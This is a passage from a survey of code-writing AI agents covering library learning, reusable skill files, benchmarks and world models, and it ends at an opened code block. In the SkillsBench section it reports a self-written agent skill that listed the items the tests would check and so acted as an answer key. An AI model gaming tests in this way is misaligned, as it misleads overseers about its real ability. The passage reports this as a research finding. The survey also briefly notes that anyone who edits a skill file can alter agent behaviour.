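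*E-Bench* (2026) let models decide when to write code in simulated product tasks. This option greatly reduced the number of function calls and often improved accuracy on tasks where a model always chose code, but made almost no difference on tasks where it never did.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that code often replaced dozens of turns with a single one, at similar quality. But code did worse on some tasks that used three MCP servers, because the script missed a case that an agent working step by step could have noticed and handled. Separate calls were also better suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the last result means, such as judging which search results are relevant, because a script has to fix its conditions in advance.

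The choice may matter less for software work. Patel and colleagues cite a study by Yang, Yu and Desell in which restricting coding agents to code actions changed their success rates by less than three points.

### The ARC-AGI-3 milestone

The evidence from the ARC-AGI-3 games is also mixed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best entries in its competition up to 30 June. Only the winner, The Duck by Tufa Labs, has its agent write code. It gives a small open model the game state as Python variables and lets the model run Python between moves. The second- and third-place entries, Reki and forge, show a model pictures of the game and have it return actions in JSON.

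Two of the three best entries did not use code, perhaps because these games have few possible actions and the player has to see the result of one before choosing the next. The winner, The Duck, did use code, but it also used a Qwen model while the other two used Gemma, so the results don't isolate the effect of code.

Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its agent worse and that letting the model improvise worked better. This suggests that ready-made functions can hinder an agent when nobody knows in advance what a task will need. However, the team attributed its gains to image input and better models, and ARC Prize gives no figures for the effect of the tools.

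Other results on ARC-AGI-3 vary even more and show that the ability to run code isn't enough to do well. On the public games, ARC Prize lists a score of 85.1% (self-reported) for a CodeAct agent from NVIDIA researchers, and 5.2% for OpenClaw, an agent with memory and code execution.

### Where fixed functions are the better choice

Suppose the accountant also wants the agent to send payment reminders. A function that sends a standard reminder to the customer's address on file can't email anyone else, but a script with full access to the mail account can. Fixed functions also make costs easier to predict, because a faulty loop in a script can call a paid service thousands of times before the model receives any output.

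Ready-made functions also simplify records and approvals. A log of tool calls shows each function, its arguments and its result, so an auditor can search it for a particular customer. The accountant can read a request to write off a €40 invoice and refuse it. To approve a script that writes off debts for 200 customers, she would have to understand the code and know which invoices it will affect. Ready-made functions also avoid the work of setting up and monitoring a sandbox, which is hard to justify for an agent that makes only a few simple calls.

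A company can combine the two designs. In Anthropic's system, a script pauses at each call to one of the developer's functions, and the developer's software carries out the call. That software can log the call, enforce a spending limit or ask for approval. Each request is labeled to show whether it came from a script, so the company could let scripts read invoices but accept write-offs only as separate tool calls. These controls work only if the sandbox gives the script no other way to reach the accounting system.

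## Learning reusable functions from solved problems

A system that writes code can also add to the language it writes in. In library learning, it does this by turning fragments of solved programs into named, reusable functions. The main difficulty is deciding which fragments are worth naming.

### Choosing functions by compression

A standard way to decide which functions to keep is to choose the library L that minimises

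length of L + total length of all the solved programs, rewritten using L

This is the minimum description length principle that AlexNot applies to single puzzles, but applied to a whole collection of programs.

Suppose a fragment of six symbols occurs five times in the solved programs. Writing it out each time takes 5 × 6 = 30 symbols. Defining it once in the library and calling it five times by a one-symbol name takes 6 + 5 = 11. If the fragment occurred only once, defining it would take seven symbols instead of six. The first term of the sum thus stops the system from turning every solution into a function.

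Shorter programs are also easier to find. With b instructions, there are b<sup>12</sup> programs of 12 steps. If one of those programs contains the six-step fragment, the new function shortens it to seven steps. The language now has b + 1 instructions, so the search covers (b + 1)<sup>7</sup> programs. For b = 10, the search shrinks from a trillion programs to about 19.5 million. At a million tests per second, it takes 20 seconds instead of 12 days.

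But a program that has no use for the new function is still 12 steps long, and finding it now takes about three times as long, because 11<sup>12</sup> is about three times 10<sup>12</sup>. With ten useless functions, the search would take 4,096 times as long. A library therefore speeds up the search only if later problems resemble the earlier ones.

### DreamCoder

The best-known library learner is DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, tested on eight kinds of task. It learns a library and a neural network together. The library makes programs shorter, and the network makes up for the larger number of instructions by estimating which ones a task is likely to need. DreamCoder repeats three phases:

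1. In the "wake" phase, it tries to solve a set of tasks. It tests programs in order of their probability according to the network, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for functions that compress those solutions and adds them to the library.
3. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the network on solved tasks and on tasks it has invented, in equal shares.

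The abstraction phase can find structure that programs share even when their text differs. One early solution doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. Both went through the list in the same way, but the parts that differed were in the middle of the code. DreamCoder rewrote the two programs in equivalent forms until it found the shared part, a function that applies any given operation to every element of a list, which programmers call "map". There were about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite the programs, too many to list, so DreamCoder stored them in a graph of about a million nodes that shares common parts, much as FlashFill's graph does.

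DreamCoder needs the dreaming phase because 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a neural network. To invent a task, it writes a random program using its library and runs it on inputs from the real tasks. It then searches for the most probable program that gives the same outputs, and trains the network to predict that program. For example, if the random program sorts a list twice, the network should learn to predict a program that sorts it once. As the library grows, the invented tasks become more varied and more like the real ones.

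#### What it learned

On 218 list problems, half of them for training, DreamCoder built up about 20 functions in layers. It first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. Finally, it sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

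DreamCoder learned text editing from 128 generated tasks and was tested on 108 problems from the 2017 SyGuS competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after. With the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entry's 82.4%. The competition entrants had a hand-made set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. However, specialised text-editing tools, including FlashFill, already solved nearly all problems of this kind.

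DreamCoder also learned to write programs that draw pictures, build towers of toy blocks, describe text patterns such as phone numbers, and fit curves. In another test, it received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam revision sheets. It began with arithmetic and general list operations, learned functions for vectors, and found programs for 93% of the laws. The data were clean and came from known equations, so the test measured DreamCoder's ability to learn a useful language more than its ability to make scientific discoveries.

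DreamCoder's most basic starting language was a small part of the 1959 version of LISP, plus a general form of recursion. With it, DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented standard functions such as map. This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning this much from such a small language was unlikely to be the best route to AI, and that it made more sense to start with a richer one.

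#### Which parts mattered

Ellis and colleagues removed library learning and the neural network one at a time, and found that the full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. The difference was largest for drawing and tower building, where the full system solved nearly all the new tasks and no alternative solved more than 60%. It also beat versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without compressing them.

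They also found that systems with deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence, because depth and success both increase during training, whether or not one causes the other.

### Stitch and LILO

Rewriting every program in many equivalent forms becomes too expensive as programs get longer. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly and checks where they match existing code. In a simplified version of their example, three programs contain these expressions:

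- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

Given the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)), Stitch starts with an empty function body and fills it in step by step. The partial function "3 + (something)" matches in four places, including the "3 + x" inside the second expression. The more specific "3 + (something × something)" matches in three. The finished function is f(a, b) = 3 + a × b, and the expressions become f(2 + 4, 2), f(4, 3 + x) and 2 × f(x, 2 + 1).

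Filling in more of a partial function never increases the number of places where it matches, and no function can save more symbols at a place than the code there contains. The total number of symbols in the matching code is therefore an upper limit on what any function built from the partial one can save. Suppose Stitch has already found a function that saves 19 symbols, like the one in the calculation above. If a partial function matches in only two places, with eight and nine symbols, it can save at most 17, so Stitch discards it and every function that could be built from it.

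Bowers and colleagues report that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, while its libraries compressed programs about as well or better. Stitch could process a few hundred long programs within minutes. But it only finds functions shared by code with the same structure. For example, 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, but Stitch can't find the shared function unless another tool first rewrites 7 × 2 as 2 × 7. Bowers and colleagues therefore suggest a small amount of rewriting before Stitch runs.

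Stitch also gives its functions names like fn0, so a person or a language model can hardly guess when to use them. *LILO* (2023), by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, combines Stitch with a language model. The model proposes programs alongside a conventional search and documents the functions Stitch extracts. LILO thus uses the model for what it does well, writing plausible code and descriptions, and leaves the choice of functions to Stitch's exact calculation.

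Building a library of functions may not be the best way to use a language model. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, cite Li and Ellis's 2024 finding that further training a model and sampling from it repeatedly did significantly better than library learners such as LILO.

### Libraries that language models rarely reuse

Several later systems dropped the compression step and prompted a language model to write useful functions directly. The papers on two of them, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, report higher accuracy in mathematics. TroVE solves word problems by writing Python, and LEGO-Prover writes proofs that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. LEGO-Prover's library contains lemmas, which are small proven statements that a longer proof can use as a program uses a function.

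Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE used their libraries. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. In its published records of successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. A looser search, for the lemmas' names only, found six cases of reuse. TroVE learned just 15 functions on 3,201 questions, not counting imports of existing Python libraries. It reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice).

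When LEGO-Prover had to use a separate library for each problem, which prevented reuse across problems, it solved only one problem fewer, though the test had just 12 problems. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested, and the improvement was statistically significant in two of them.

*LEGO-Prover* argued that many lemmas can't be reused directly but help the model as examples. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of a lemma would have to change before it appeared in a proof. Lemmas shown to the model resembled parts of a single proof more than other lemmas did, so the model was using them. But they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of two proofs, so there was no sign that a lemma learned on one problem helped with another.

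The gains in accuracy seem to have come from extra computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by the simpler system it had beaten, and 14 times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. TroVE wrote 15 programs per question and took a majority vote, but Sesterhenn and colleagues concluded that its original baseline had used far fewer programs. They also corrected TroVE's code to vote on all 15 programs. The original code had split them into three groups, picked one from each and voted on those three.

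| Comparison | Simpler system | Library system |
|---|---|---|
| TroVE, as first reported | 12% | 20% |
| TroVE, same number of programs, corrected vote | 24% | 25% |
| LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, same number of attempts | 23.1% | 29.3% |
| LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, same cost | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| LEGO-Prover with o3-mini, same number of attempts | 19.4% | 27.8% |
| LEGO-Prover with o3-mini, same cost | 19.4% | 15.3% |

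TroVE's remaining one-point advantage is not significant. The LEGO-Prover rows are based on 10% to 20% of the test problems, so small differences there mean little, but LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears with both models.

These three studies share an author and cover only two systems, both in mathematics. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions are too varied for reuse, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. If so, the systems might still learn useful libraries from more repetitive tasks. Outside mathematics, however, the paper on DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own functions, reports top results on a benchmark for AI assistants but little direct reuse.

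DreamCoder and Stitch avoid part of this problem because a function that only one program needs fails their compression test. Every function they keep is therefore reused in past programs, but may not be useful in future ones. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend returning to such methods, which LILO uses, and comparing systems given the same amount of compute.

### Pang's library of whole programs

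Eric Pang built his ARC-AGI-2 system on DreamCoder's idea of a growing library, but kept whole Python programs instead of compressed fragments. For each puzzle, the system runs every library program on the examples and scores the results. It then prompts a language model, Grok-4, to write new programs, giving it two promising ones and the differences between their outputs and the correct grids. The best new program joins the library even if it doesn't solve the puzzle.

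In *arc agi*, Pang (2025) reports that one pass through 1,000 public training puzzles produced a library of 538 programs. The system then wrote ten programs for each test puzzle and scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a result ARC Prize verified. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1. An earlier attempt to use DreamCoder itself on ARC-AGI-1, with 77 hand-made operations, solved 4.5% of a public set.

Pang's collection is closer to the versions of DreamCoder that memorised whole solutions than to the library of program abstractions that ARC Prize describes. The difference may matter less for Pang's system, because a language model can copy a useful part of a program and change the rest, which DreamCoder's search couldn't do.

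It is unclear how much the library helped. Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, about ten points lower than Pang's system on each. But the system also made ten attempts per puzzle and showed the model its mistakes, and Pang reports no run with the same number of attempts and an empty library. Given the results for TroVE and LEGO-Prover, that comparison would be useful.

### Reuse in robot programs

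Robot tasks are more repetitive than competition mathematics. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) applied Stitch to programs for a simulated robot that moves objects and helps feed a person. A language model starts with five functions, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and writes a sequence of calls for each request. A second model judges whether the program does what the user asked, and ordinary code checks that the calls are valid. The first model can revise a rejected program up to five times.

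Stitch then looks for repeated sequences in all the accepted programs. Many of its suggestions are not valid robot actions, so SkillComposer filters them and keeps up to ten. Another language model names and describes them, producing functions such as "hand_object_to_user". The library depends on how well the second model judges programs, because a bad program that it accepts also becomes material for new functions.

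Woods and Seifi tested the system with and without the evaluator and the learned functions, using 20 requests in each of two settings and five runs of each.

| Type of request | Neither | Functions only | Evaluator only | Both | Calls per program, evaluator only | Calls per program, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one object | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 24% | 24% | 76% | 40% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
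| Several actions | 32% | 32% | 100% | 96% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Planning towards a goal | 8% | 0% | 68% | 76% | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Helping a person | 14% | 16% | 94% | 86% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Helping a person in several steps | 2% | 4% | 98% | 100% | 10.4 | 5.5 |

Here the model did reuse what it had learned. In the full system, learned functions made up 86% of the calls in programs for planning tasks and 56% in programs for helping a person in several steps. They roughly halved the length of both kinds of program and cut the time needed to write the second kind from 54 to 28 seconds.

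But nearly all of the improvement in success came from the evaluator. Adding learned functions to the evaluator raised success in two categories, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was a fall from 76% to 40% in spatial reasoning, although results in that category varied widely. Without the evaluator, programs averaged fewer than two calls, so Stitch had few sequences to learn from.

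In a further test with 12 people who had little or no programming experience, 11 preferred the full system to a language model alone. They needed an average of 1.9 requests to rearrange objects on a table with the full system, compared with 5.8 with the language model alone. The language model alone had neither the evaluator nor the learned functions, so their preference doesn't show which of the two they valued. Woods and Seifi also expect the model to get worse at choosing functions as the library grows, and suggest showing it only the ones relevant to each request.

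## Agents that store new skills as code

An agent that saves skills as it works usually keeps a function because it seemed to work once, so the quality of its library depends heavily on how the agent judges success. Compression-based systems such as DreamCoder instead look for functions shared by several programs that solved tasks.

### The life of a skill in Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, described an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them, and its only goal is to discover as many different things as it can. A skill such as crafting a stone shovel goes through these steps, each of which can fail in its own way:

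1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's possessions, surroundings and record so far. Sometimes the task is impossible. Voyager proposed crafting a copper sword, which the game didn't have.
2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task, using ready-made functions for basic actions such as mining. It may call functions that don't exist, or try to burn cobblestone as fuel.
3. The harness runs the function. The game reports that the shovel needs two more sticks, so GPT-4 adds code that makes sticks from planks. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.
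4. A separate GPT-4 prompt judges whether the agent succeeded. It can be wrong in either direction. It once failed to recognise that spider string in the agent's possession meant the agent had beaten a spider. Wrongly accepting a failure is worse, because a broken function then enters the library.
5. The system stores the function with a short description. A function that passed the check may still be too specific, for example if it only works next to a crafting table.
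6. For a later task, the system retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match a rough plan. If the description is poor, the right skill may not be among them.
7. New functions can call stored ones. That makes complex skills easier to write, but an error in the code for making sticks then affects every tool that needs sticks.
8. Later systems also revise or delete stored skills. An edit can break a skill that worked, and a skill that nobody updates can stop working when the software it controls changes.

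Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents from text-based tasks, so this comparison is less informative than their tests of Voyager with parts removed.

In one of these tests, the agent started in a new world with no possessions and was given four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful runs and how many of three runs succeeded. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, completed none of the four tasks without Voyager's library.

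| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

The library cut the number of rounds by a fifth to a half, but Voyager usually succeeded without it. During free exploration, Voyager without the library tended to stop finding new items in the later stages. Other parts mattered at least as much. Removing the success check reduced the number of items found by 73%, and replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with random ones reduced it by 93%.

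### Tools that one model writes for another

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) presents a system that divides work between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 writes a Python function for one type of task from a few solved examples, then turns further examples into tests and runs them. If the function passes, GPT-4 packages it with examples of how to turn a request into a function call, and GPT-3.5 Turbo handles all later requests.

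Suppose a request costs 15 cents with the expensive model and 1 cent with the cheap one, and making the tool takes ten requests to the expensive model. The tool costs $1.50 to make and saves 14 cents per use, so it pays for itself on the 11th use and loses money if the task comes up only twice.

According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), the system's six test sets included tracking objects, logic puzzles and scheduling meetings, and the cheaper model performed comparably to larger ones. These tasks have a fixed structure, so a single function can cover every case of a given task. The survey also describes CREATOR, which tested tool-making on 2,000 problems that existing tools could not adequately solve. ChatGPT reached up to 75.5% accuracy when given hints.

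### Skills for websites

In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a website and practises on it before receiving any tasks from users. GPT-4o proposes short, reusable tasks, such as identifying a pill by its colour and the text printed on it. The agent tries the task, and a language model judges the attempt from screenshots and a record of the actions. If the attempt succeeds, the model turns the actions into a Python function, which the system tests and debugs, generating inputs where needed.

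For example, this debugging fixed the pill function, which first failed because several buttons on the page matched "Search". The revised version picks out the right button and includes a log of the problem for future use.

Zheng and colleagues ran 160 rounds of practice on each website. They tested the agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. The average relative gain in success rate is 31.8% in the paper's abstract but 39.8% in its results section. The paper also reports a 39.8% gain on 57 tasks on four live websites, where people checked the results. These gains are relative, so an agent that improves from completing 20% of tasks to 26.4% has gained 32%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained 54.3% on WebArena by using functions that the stronger agent had written.

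Agent Skill Induction, another system from 2025, learns while doing its tasks instead of practising beforehand. When an attempt seems to have worked, the system turns part of it into a function and repeats the task using that function. It keeps the function only if the second attempt also succeeds. This check doesn't need invented test inputs, but it shows only that the function works on a task the agent had already solved.

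### A common format for skills

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025. A skill in this format is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also include scripts and reference files. Nigam and Saboo (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, a guide from Google, explain that an agent loads a skill in three stages:

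| What the agent loads | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At the start, for every skill | About 100 tokens |
| Instructions | When the agent decides the skill is relevant | Under 5,000 tokens |
| Scripts and reference files | When the instructions call for them | Varies |

The charity's skill might have the description "Reformats donor names as surname and initial", instructions for handling double surnames, and a script that reformats the names. If each description takes about 100 tokens, an agent with ten skills starts with about 1,000 tokens of descriptions. Loading the full instructions for all ten would take 10,000 tokens if each set were 1,000 tokens long. But the descriptions for 2,000 skills would take 200,000 tokens, so a large collection needs a search function.

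The guide also describes a "skill factory", in which an agent writes new skills for itself. The agent starts with a skill for creating skills, which contains the format's rules and a finished example. If asked for a way to review Python code for security flaws, it writes a new SKILL.md file that also works in more than 40 other products. A correctly formatted skill can still contain bad advice, and the pattern includes no automatic check for this. Nigam and Saboo recommend that a person review each generated skill and that developers test it before use.

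In practice, most skills in this format contain little or no code. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills at the end of April 2026, some of them probably duplicates. Of the 767,430 they could download, 60% had only one file, and Python files made up 7% of all the files. An agent has to write any code it needs from scratch each time it uses a text-only skill.

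### Expert-written and self-written skills

SkillsBench measures whether skills help agents complete tasks. It has 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and a fixed set of tests checks each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without skills written by people. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

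Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models are already proficient. In one task, the agent has to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, most agents devised their own statistical methods and failed. With the skill, which names the method US government hydrologists use and gives the exact function calls, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

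These results apply to good skills on tasks that need them. The organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and chose skills that ranked in the top quarter on a quality score the organisers devised. On that score, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, while public skills averaged 6.2. Even so, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

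Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. Each agent studied a task and wrote skills for it in one session, then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

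Self-written skills lowered success by 8 to 12 points, but not always because the skills were bad. In 10 of 12 examined runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill files. Unopened files can't easily explain an 11-point loss, so the setup itself may have lowered the scores. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort the agent needed for the task.

When agents did use their own skills, some errors became harder to catch. In one skill, an agent stated as fact that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, so both attempts reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert had warned against this assumption in the human-written skill. The organisers later changed the test to accept millimetres too. The clearest success for a self-written skill was also misleading, because the skill listed the specific items that the tests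 would check and so served as an answer key for that one task.

The size of the harm also varies between editions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier edition, with 86 tasks and seven agents, in which self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average. The editions are hard to compare because, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have changed. Self-written skills did not help in either edition.

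### Finding a skill and following it

In the main SkillsBench test, the right skills are directly available to each agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tests agents on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under more realistic conditions. Some agents were told to load the right skills, some had to decide for themselves, some had to pick out the right skills from irrelevant ones, and some had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Agents solved substantially fewer tasks even when the expert-written skills were still directly available. One model, Kimi, loaded skills far more readily than another but didn't solve more tasks as a result.

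Li and colleagues likewise found that most failures came after the agent had opened the right skill. Part of the problem is that prose is often imprecise. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. An agent would read a skill, type "put" where the game only accepted "move", get the reply "Nothing happens", and read the same skill again.

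GPT-4o-mini won 82 of 402 games when the skills were automatically rewritten to list each procedure's inputs and conditions alongside the exact commands, compared with 47 using the original prose. The rewritten skills also used about 23% fewer input tokens. Without the exact commands, the lists did worse than prose. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model that still lost 80% of the games, so newer models may benefit less from the rewrite.

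### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Developers often let a model shorten or update a skill without testing the result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied what happens when a model does this repeatedly. Six models each rewrote expert skills thirty times, with instructions to find problems and improve the skills. The models had no tasks to test them on and no information about how well the skills worked. Agents using the same models then attempted SkillsBench with the rewritten skills.

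The average success rate fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite, 10.9 after the fifth and 14.6 after the thirtieth. All six models did worse with the final version than with the original. On LogicBench, a set of logic questions, having a skill no longer helped after thirty rewrites. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, models scored 78.7% with the rewritten skills and 81.1% with none.

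To find out why, Guo and colleagues tested what each model already knew about the topic by having it write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs and code blocks, and had a language model check which of the ten contained each item. For the donor list, all ten might include "keep a copy of the original file", but none "this charity files Spanish donors under both surnames".

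After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten versions remained, compared with only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. The models mainly kept what they could have written themselves and lost most of what only the expert knew. The gap was similar when a second language model repeated the check on 20 tasks.

Guo and colleagues then put the lost items back to see which ones mattered:

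| Skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus lost items found in at least one of the ten versions | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Plus lost items found in none of them | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Plus all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items the models never wrote recovered twice as much performance as restoring the other lost items. The amount of text restored doesn't seem to explain the difference, because restoring everything added only 1.3 points more.

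These results led to SkillDiff, a method that leaves the expert's text unchanged. It tags every item that none of the ten versions contained and adds a note telling the agent to include those items in its plan. Success on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average, and all six models improved. The gains for individual models are less certain because, with 87 tasks, 4.8 points is about four tasks, and the smallest gain, 1.1 points, is one. The baseline was the untagged skill, so the note alone might have helped by making agents follow the skill more closely, regardless of which items were tagged.

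### Skills from existing code

Skills that an agent derives from its own attempts can't include methods it never managed to carry out. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, instead took skills from software that people had written and maintained. Their system, Code2Skill, scanned 19,769 popular projects on GitHub and produced just over a million skills.

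One skill comes from a program that looks up internet addresses over a connection it keeps open. If the connection has gone stale, the program should close it, open a new one and try again once. If a new connection fails, it should report the error. The skill records this procedure with its limits and a link to the original code.

To check a skill, one language model tries to rebuild the code from the skill alone, and another compares the result with the original. For example, if the rebuilt program retries forever, the skill may have left out the retry limit. This check doesn't run the code, so it can't detect bugs in the original. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of accepted skills accurate and 80% worth keeping.

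Tong and colleagues tested nine model setups on eight benchmarks. Skills from the collection raised the average score from 42.9 to 47.9 and improved 57 of the 72 results. All nine setups improved on the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gain could be leakage, because the projects' current code already contains the fixes for those bugs, and skills taken from it could reveal them.

Code2Skill's collection averaged 49.5 on seven benchmarks, while three collections based on agents' own attempts scored 27.9 (ExpeL), 31.0 (Trace2Skill) and 32.8 (SkillRL). The gap is large, but Tong and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and used one interface for all the collections. That probably put the skills from agents' attempts at a disadvantage, because such skills are often closely tied to the tools and tasks that produced them. Code2Skill's collection is also much broader. The comparison therefore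 suggests that existing code is a good starting point, but it doesn't show that an agent gains little from experience of its own job, which can teach it things no public project contains, such as the charity's rule about Spanish surnames.

### Which feedback improves a skill

Feedback helps most when it contains information that the model didn't already have. Minecraft's message about missing sticks and the example answers that the tool-making system used as tests both contained such information. A model that rewrites a skill without feedback can use only the old skill and its own knowledge, so it can't reliably tell an unusual but essential instruction from an unnecessary one.

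A model's opinion of an attempt is somewhere in between. Voyager and SkillWeaver both relied on one, and in Voyager it made a large difference. But the model judged the results of a real attempt, such as the agent's inventory or a screenshot, rather than guessing from the skill's code whether it would work. Running a skill also doesn't help much if the test contains the same mistake. For example, a script that wrongly treats its inputs as millimetres will pass a test that does the same.

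No study has compared all these kinds of feedback on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, so this ranking is partly inferred from results on different systems. Skills can also get worse even when agents use feedback to revise them. Guo and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents revised skills using records of their own runs, and accuracy rose at first, then fell within four rounds. They also warn that a rewritten skill can pass the available tests but lose something that another task needs. It is safer to change only the part that caused a failure, test the old and new versions on tasks the model hasn't seen, and keep the old version in case the new one does worse.

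### Storing a skill or changing the weights

Storing a skill is an alternative to training the model further, and it takes effect immediately. Like a change to the harness, a stored skill is easy to read and undo, and it can work with another model, as GPT-4o-mini's results with GPT-4o's functions show. But the agent has to find the skill, spend tokens reading it and then follow it, and agents often fail at one of these steps. Anyone who can edit the file, including an attacker, can also change what the agent does.

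Training removes the need to find and read a file. It can also improve abilities that are hard to write down, such as noticing that a web page hasn't finished loading. But it requires access to the weights, many examples and far more computation, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. If the charity changes its rule about surnames, an employee can edit one line of a skill, whereas undoing a trained habit may take further training.

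*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies learning from stored experience and reinforcement learning as separate routes to better agents. SAGE and SkillRL combine the two. SAGE trains a model on sequences of similar tasks, so that a skill it writes for one task is available for the next, and rewards it for skills that prove useful. SkillRL summarises an agent's successes and failures as skills, and updates them while reinforcement learning trains the model to use them. Both systems store skills in a library outside the model and train the model's weights to make better use of that library.

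This matters for the comparison with Code2Skill, in which SkillRL's skills scored 32.8. Tong and colleagues compared collections of skills, so the result probably leaves out whatever SkillRL gains from training a model to use its own. A fairer test would run one trained model with each collection, and again with no skills to show how much of the improvement comes from training.

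## Programs as models of an unfamiliar environment

Besides skills, which record how to do something, an agent can write code that models how its environment behaves, then test plans on that code before acting. Researchers call such a program an executable world model. Its core is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the predicted next state. This helps most when the agent needs to limit its real actions, as in a game that counts every move, because it can run the function thousands of times in little computing time.

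### A three-move plan

Suppose an agent controls a blue square on this grid and can press "up", "down", "left" or "right". It doesn't know the rules, but it guesses that it has to reach the yellow cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | grey | yellow |
| Row 2 | | | |
| Row 1 | blue | | grey |

The agent presses "right", sees the square move from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and writes a first model:

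```python
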